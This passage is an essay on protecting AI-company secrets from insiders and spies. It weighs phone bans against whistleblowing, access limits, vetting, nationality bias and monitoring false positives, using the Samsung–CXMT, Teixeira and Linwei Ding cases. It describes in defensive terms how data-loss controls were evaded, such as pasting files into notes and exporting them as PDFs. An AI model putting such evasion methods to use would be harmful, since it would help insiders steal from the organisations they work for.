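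Secrecy agreements are a greater obstacle to whistleblowers than phone lockers are. RAND's level 3 includes a separate agreement for each restricted group, and at level 4 the company reviews what staff publish. These agreements should state that they don't prevent anyone from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who discloses one to warn about a dangerous but legal practice, and many disputes about AI safety may involve such practices.

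For those cases, a protected reporting channel is the main reply to the objection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put whistleblower reporting and protection at level 2 and the phone rule at level 4, so a company that follows their order will have a channel before it starts collecting phones. But the channel has to lead to someone with the power to act. OpenAI's employees reached both executives and the board and still felt that nothing happened. A channel is more credible if it ends with someone outside the company who can read the restricted minutes, such as an auditor cleared to work in the secure room.

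### Limiting the ban to selected meetings

Applying the rule only to meetings that need it reduces all of these burdens. A researcher who attends 20 meetings a week and leaves a phone outside one of them can still look things up, reply to family and keep a personal record during the other 19.

Managers may be tempted to apply the rule to meetings that don't need it, because labeling a meeting sensitive gives them a smaller audience and no recordings when they have an awkward decision to announce. To discourage this, someone outside the project should approve each series of restricted meetings and name the secret that the rule protects. The approval should have an end date.

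Wednesday's review would pass this test easily, because the training method is a specific secret that will stay valuable for about another year. A meeting about complaints over the project's safety would usually fail it, even if the same twelve people attended. If the complaint can't be explained without describing the method, the group can use the secure room for that part and discuss the rest elsewhere, where they can keep their phones.

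## What a determined adversary can still obtain

Suppose a review of a training method goes to plan. The phones stay on their owners' desks, the room contains no hidden recorder, and the code opens only on the computers in the locked room. Afterwards, twelve people still know how the method works. Some have taken notes, and one may have typed a summary for a colleague who missed the meeting.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe usually exists in code, internal documents and its developers' heads, so a thief can go after whichever is easiest to reach. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible for attackers at all five of RAND's levels. Rivals can also sometimes learn what they need without stealing anything. For example, once a company sells a model that visibly reasons before it answers, everyone can see that the idea works.

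### Memory and handwritten notes

South Korean prosecutors say that an engineer used a pen to copy Samsung's recipe for making 18-nanometre DRAM, a type of computer memory chip. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (more than $1 billion) developing the chip. Investigators concluded that the engineer, surnamed Park, wrote the recipe on 12 notebook pages in September 2016 before leaving to join CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, according to 채 (2026), in *"100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다*. The notes allegedly covered about 600 steps, including temperatures, chemical ratios and timings. domain-b's *South Korea indicts 10 in multi-trillion won chip espionage* reports that the copying took several days and got around Samsung's controls on downloads and cameras.

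Prosecutors said CXMT then used the notes to rebuild the process, according to a report carried by 96.3 Jack FM. Nobody caught the alleged theft for about six years. In 2022, investigators searching a server in a different technology-theft case found a presentation file with photographs of the Samsung recipe. Park reportedly complained to a colleague that someone had taken pictures after he had told them not to.

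Park is a fugitive in China, under an Interpol red notice, so he has not answered the allegation in court. Prosecutors have charged ten other people. One of them, a former Samsung manager surnamed Jeon, received seven years in prison in April 2026. *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고* (이, 2026) reports that an appeal court cut this to five years on 22 October, partly because he had testified in related cases. Both sides then had a week to appeal to the Supreme Court. In February the Supreme Court had overturned another former manager's six-year sentence and sent his case back, because the lower court had not ruled separately on acquiring, using and passing on the secrets.

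Most of the remaining defendants say they did not know of any stolen recipe and that former Samsung engineers rebuilt the process from experience and memory. Jeon argued at his first trial that this was possible, and on appeal he said it was not. He had a reason to please the court by then, but simple arithmetic supports his second answer. If an engineer remembers each of 600 steps correctly with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole recipe right is:

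0.99^600 ≈ 0.24%

On average, six steps would be wrong. Several engineers could compare memories and test the doubtful steps, so the defence isn't absurd, but 12 pages of notes would save them a lot of work.

Wednesday's method is much easier to remember because it fits on one whiteboard. The organiser can hand out numbered paper and lock it up with the project's files afterwards, but this protects a long table of settings and does almost nothing for an idea that takes two sentences to explain. The software flaw from Friday's briefing is just as easy to remember, and the best protection is to fix the software quickly.

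### Paper from a building without phones

Jack Teixeira, the Air National Guardsman whose leak led the Pentagon to order device detection in its secure rooms, worked in a top-secret facility that banned phones, but he took the secrets out on paper. CBS News reports that he and two colleagues were the only people there at night, and that their main duties were to check the heating and air conditioning and answer the telephones. The unit had no rules on printing during those shifts.

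Teixeira "accessed and printed hundreds of classified documents", a prosecutor said at his plea hearing (WOKV). He shared photographs of documents on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, along with classified passages he had rewritten (Benjamin, 2023, *Air Force Inspector General Releases Report on Discord Leaks*).

Colleagues saw Teixeira reading secret intelligence that he did not need for his job and, a month later, copying from it onto a Post-it note. Supervisors told him to shred his notes but did not alert the authorities because they feared that security officials might "overreact", according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). The inspector general found that some members of the unit knew of as many as four incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman*. The leak ended only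 after the documents had appeared online. The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*.

The phone ban may have affected how Teixeira worked. A phone can photograph a screen without leaving a trace, but someone without one has to print the page or copy it out, and a printer can keep a record of every job. No one was checking in Teixeira's case. A company that bans phones from a room should therefore also decide who may print there and have someone outside the team check the printer's records each week.

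His supervisors stayed silent because they feared how security officials would respond, and that is harder to fix. People are more likely to report a Post-it note if they expect it to lead to a conversation and a temporary limit on access, with harsher measures only if officials find more.

### Files, chats and calendars

No rule about phones would have stopped Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, from taking the company's files. He uploaded more than 2,000 pages from Google's network to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned in December 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents contained trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers that Google uses to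 train large AI models, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports.

Google had software to catch uploads of company files. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted text from such files into a note-taking app on his work laptop and uploaded the notes as PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection. In early December 2023, Google detected more uploads, which Ding had made from China, and an investigator questioned him about them. Google searched his full network history only after learning, near the end of the month, that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a start-up's chief executive. It then found the earlier uploads, the oldest of which he had made about 19 months before.

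A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade-secret convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

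Wednesday's review creates the same kind of material. The slides sit on a shared drive, the calendar entry lists the method and everyone who attended, and people continue to argue in a chat thread about whether the method works. The chat is often the biggest risk because people write there as freely as they talk, the history stays for years, and anyone who joins the channel later can usually read all of it. Someone who steals one password might learn more from the thread than from a recording of the meeting.

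The company can keep one written summary in a restricted folder and ask people not to discuss the method in chat. A calendar entry needs only a room, a time and a dull project name. AI assistants that search company files need the same access limits as their users, because the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI allegedly used one to choose the room. Old copies should have a deletion date, unless the law requires the company to keep them.

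### Conversations outside the room

People keep talking after the meeting, in the lift, at lunch and in the taxi to the airport. Most leaks of this kind involve no disloyalty: a researcher who has spent six months on a problem wants to tell someone who will appreciate the answer, and the people who would appreciate it most tend to work for competitors.

In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026), Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, says an approach to an executive rarely begins with a request for secrets and may begin at a conference, through a business introduction, over drinks or on a dating app. The signs he describes are a relationship that moves unusually fast, repeated questions about sensitive work, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets. Each of these also happens in honest friendships, so a company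 should treat them as reasons to ask for advice. It helps to agree in advance on a polite way to end the subject, such as "I can't talk about training."

### How a recruiter reaches someone

Money is the simplest inducement. CXMT offered Korean engineers at least double their previous pay after tax, 채 reports. Prosecutors believe that three later recruits earned three to five times their Samsung salaries, or 1.5 to 3 billion won (roughly $1 million to $2 million) over four to six years. Some recruits joined on paper through a fertilizer company. The judge who first sentenced Jeon counted in his favor that Samsung may not have paid people enough for keeping its secrets. Paying well won't stop everyone, but it makes a recruiter's offer less attractive.

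A career offer may tempt someone who would refuse a bribe. Ding began taking files while a Chinese start-up was courting him. Wang (2026) reports in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets* that in August 2026 a South Korean court upheld an 18-month sentence for a former employee of the memory maker SK Hynix, who had leaked image-sensor secrets to Chinese companies while looking for a new job. Job interviews reward candidates for showing what they know. A rival can also legally hire a researcher, who will still remember what they learned in the old job.

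An adversary can use a relationship to reach someone whom money can't. O'Neill advises giving colleagues a way to intervene in such cases, since the boss may be too attached to listen to a warning.

Pressure can begin after a person has accepted the job. Jeon said in a written statement that CXMT's chief executive pressed former Samsung staff to bring him Samsung's recipe. An engineer who has moved his family abroad and angered his old employer would find it hard to refuse. States can also threaten relatives or exploit debts. There is little public evidence of coercion at AI companies, but anyone who gave in to a threat would have good reason to hide it.

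AI companies have responded by hiring counterintelligence staff, whose job is to detect and stop spies. Anthropic hired nine in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November, according to workforce data from Revelio Labs that Reuters compiled and Ma reports. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most salaries fall between $200,000 and $500,000, so paying Anthropic's 2026 recruits would cost about $7 million to $17 million a year.

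The figures count new hires but do not separate those who deal with attempts to recruit staff as spies from those who track hackers. The hiring suggests that the companies no longer expect lockers and firewalls to be enough. Experienced people are scarce, and a new team needs time to learn what normal behaviour looks like at a research company before it can recognise suspicious behaviour.

### Limiting what one person can take

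*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers who study insider threats argue the OpenAI recorder case calls for tighter controls on what employees can access. The most useful control is still to tell fewer people, and a company can do this within a team as well as between teams. For example, a colleague who measures how well Wednesday's method performs needs the scores but not the recipe. A rival can still hire several people and combine what each of them knows, which is roughly how the CXMT defendants say their memories were used.

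Vetting checks a person's past, so a check at hiring would probably not have identified the people in these cases, who had good records. Teixeira held a top secret clearance, Jeon had worked at Samsung for 28 years, and Ding had been at Google for three years before he took anything. Repeating the check every year or two and asking staff to declare outside jobs and company directorships have a better chance of catching someone like Ding, though he could have lied on the form. Vetting to government standards takes longer and may need the government's help.

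Access logs are useful only if someone reviews them and each entry identifies the right person. Google's network history contained Ding's uploads for over a year before anyone checked. The indictment also alleged that another employee scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so the door records showed him at work.

Two-person approval means that nobody can print, export or copy a sensitive file alone. Using the earlier illustration, in which each person is 98 percent likely to be trustworthy, the chance that both people in a pair are not is:

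0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or one in 2,500

The calculation assumes that a thief can't choose the second person. In practice, people approve requests from colleagues they like, and they barely read requests when they get dozens a week. The company should assign approvers from another team and require a second approval only for a few actions, such as moving a restricted file off the network. This still wouldn't stop someone from disclosing what they remember.

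Exit procedures come too late to stop someone who takes material before resigning. Ding had finished most of his uploads eight months before he resigned, and Park allegedly filled his notebook before he left. When someone gives notice, the company should close unneeded accounts the same day, review the past year of downloads and printing, collect equipment and papers, and remind the person which subjects remain secret. In California, contract clauses that forbid working for a competitor are generally void.

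### Suspicion that falls on the wrong people

Any system that looks for rare thieves will mostly find honest people. Suppose that a company has 2,000 employees, two of whom are stealing secrets. Its monitoring software flags 90 percent of thieves and 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag on average 1.8 thieves and about 20 honest employees, so the chance that a flagged person is guilty is:

1.8 / (1.8 + 20) ≈ 8%

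An alert can justify a discreet check of the records, but a company that suspends everyone its software flags will suspend eleven innocent people for each thief it stops. Even after an investigation, people can read too much into the evidence. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria thought the trial had shown Ding's theft to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and that this did not prove he had colluded with the Chinese government.

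Watching only staff from certain countries would save managers effort, but it works badly as a filter. A government can more easily threaten someone whose parents live under its control. But if 300 of the 2,000 employees came from one country and so did one of the two thieves, excluding all 300 would remove 299 honest people and leave the other thief in place. Teixeira was an American who leaked American secrets, and CXMT recruited Koreans from a Korean company.

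A policy that singles out employees by nationality does lasting damage. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said that it encouraged bias against scientists of Chinese descent. Employees who expect their employer to suspect them because of their passport are less likely to report an approach from a stranger, even though they may well be the first people a state's recruiters approach. US law generally forbids employers to treat people worse because of their national origin. Export rules can require a licence before some foreign nationals see particular technologies, and a company should restrict access by nationality only where those rules require it. Otherwise, it can base access on what each job requires, investigate conduct, and let anyone under suspicion see and answer the evidence before it decides.

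### Are device bans mostly for show?

These thefts give sceptics good reason to doubt that phone bans prevent leaks. Teixeira's facility banned phones and still lost hundreds of pages, Samsung's camera controls allegedly didn't stop someone from copying information by hand, and Ding used the company's own network. Phone lockers are visible and cheap, so executives can cite them as evidence of security while leaving the shared drive open to everyone. Lockers may even do harm if people speak more freely because the room feels safe.

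The cases are a biased sample, though, because the thefts that reach court are ones that succeeded and that somebody noticed. If spyware on a researcher's phone records nothing because the phone is in another room, there is no court case or news report. The sceptic's examples show that a ban leaves other routes open, but not how much it prevents.

The main reply is that phones offer an attacker an unusually cheap and safe route. Someone who infects a phone from abroad gets every word of every meeting its owner attends, without trusting an accomplice or entering the building. Recruiting a participant is riskier. Suppose that each person a recruiter approaches has a 10 percent chance of agreeing and a 20 percent chance of reporting the approach, and otherwise says nothing. The chance that the recruiter finds a willing person before somebody reports it is about:

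0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20) ≈ 33%

These percentages are invented, and a careful recruiter would choose targets well and hint before asking. But a failed recruitment attempt can alert the company, while a failed attempt to infect a phone usually goes unnoticed. A recruit's memory of a meeting is also less useful than a recording. The table shows which methods the ban pushes each kind of adversary toward.

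| Adversary | Easiest route with phones in the room | Easiest route without them |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | A malicious app on a participant's phone | A stolen password |
| Competitor | A participant who records or photographs | Hiring a participant |
| Insider at the meeting | Their own phone | Memory, then notes written afterwards |
| Leading state | Spyware that needs no action by the owner | Breaking into company computers, recruiting staff |

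The ban does work against opportunists, because a hobbyist has no affordable replacement for a phone's microphone. But the sceptic is right that it is seldom the first thing to spend effort on, since few opportunists care about a meeting when they could steal a password and sell it.

A device ban hinders a competitor more. Without photographs or a recording, the competitor has to hire someone who attended the meeting, wait for them to start, and rely on their memory. If the new employee brings documents, the competitor risks a lawsuit or prosecution. This is a real obstacle to obtaining a method with hundreds of settings, but it hardly protects an idea that can be stated in two sentences, and the criticism that the ban is for show is mostly fair in that case.

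A device ban is weakest against an insider who attends the meeting, because it depends on that person's cooperation and they can still remember what they hear. It does prevent them from recording openly, and without a recording they have less evidence to show a buyer that the information is genuine. Limiting who attends protects the company far better.

A leading state has the money to use every route in the table and can withstand a failed recruitment. The ban still removes the route it would probably prefer, an infected phone, because losing one doesn't put anyone at risk of prison. Without that route, the state may have to risk an agent it has spent years placing. The ban's benefit depends on what else the company has secured. If the twelve researchers leave their phones outside on Wednesday and then discuss the method on ordinary laptops in an ordinary chat channel, the state can read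 the discussion there.
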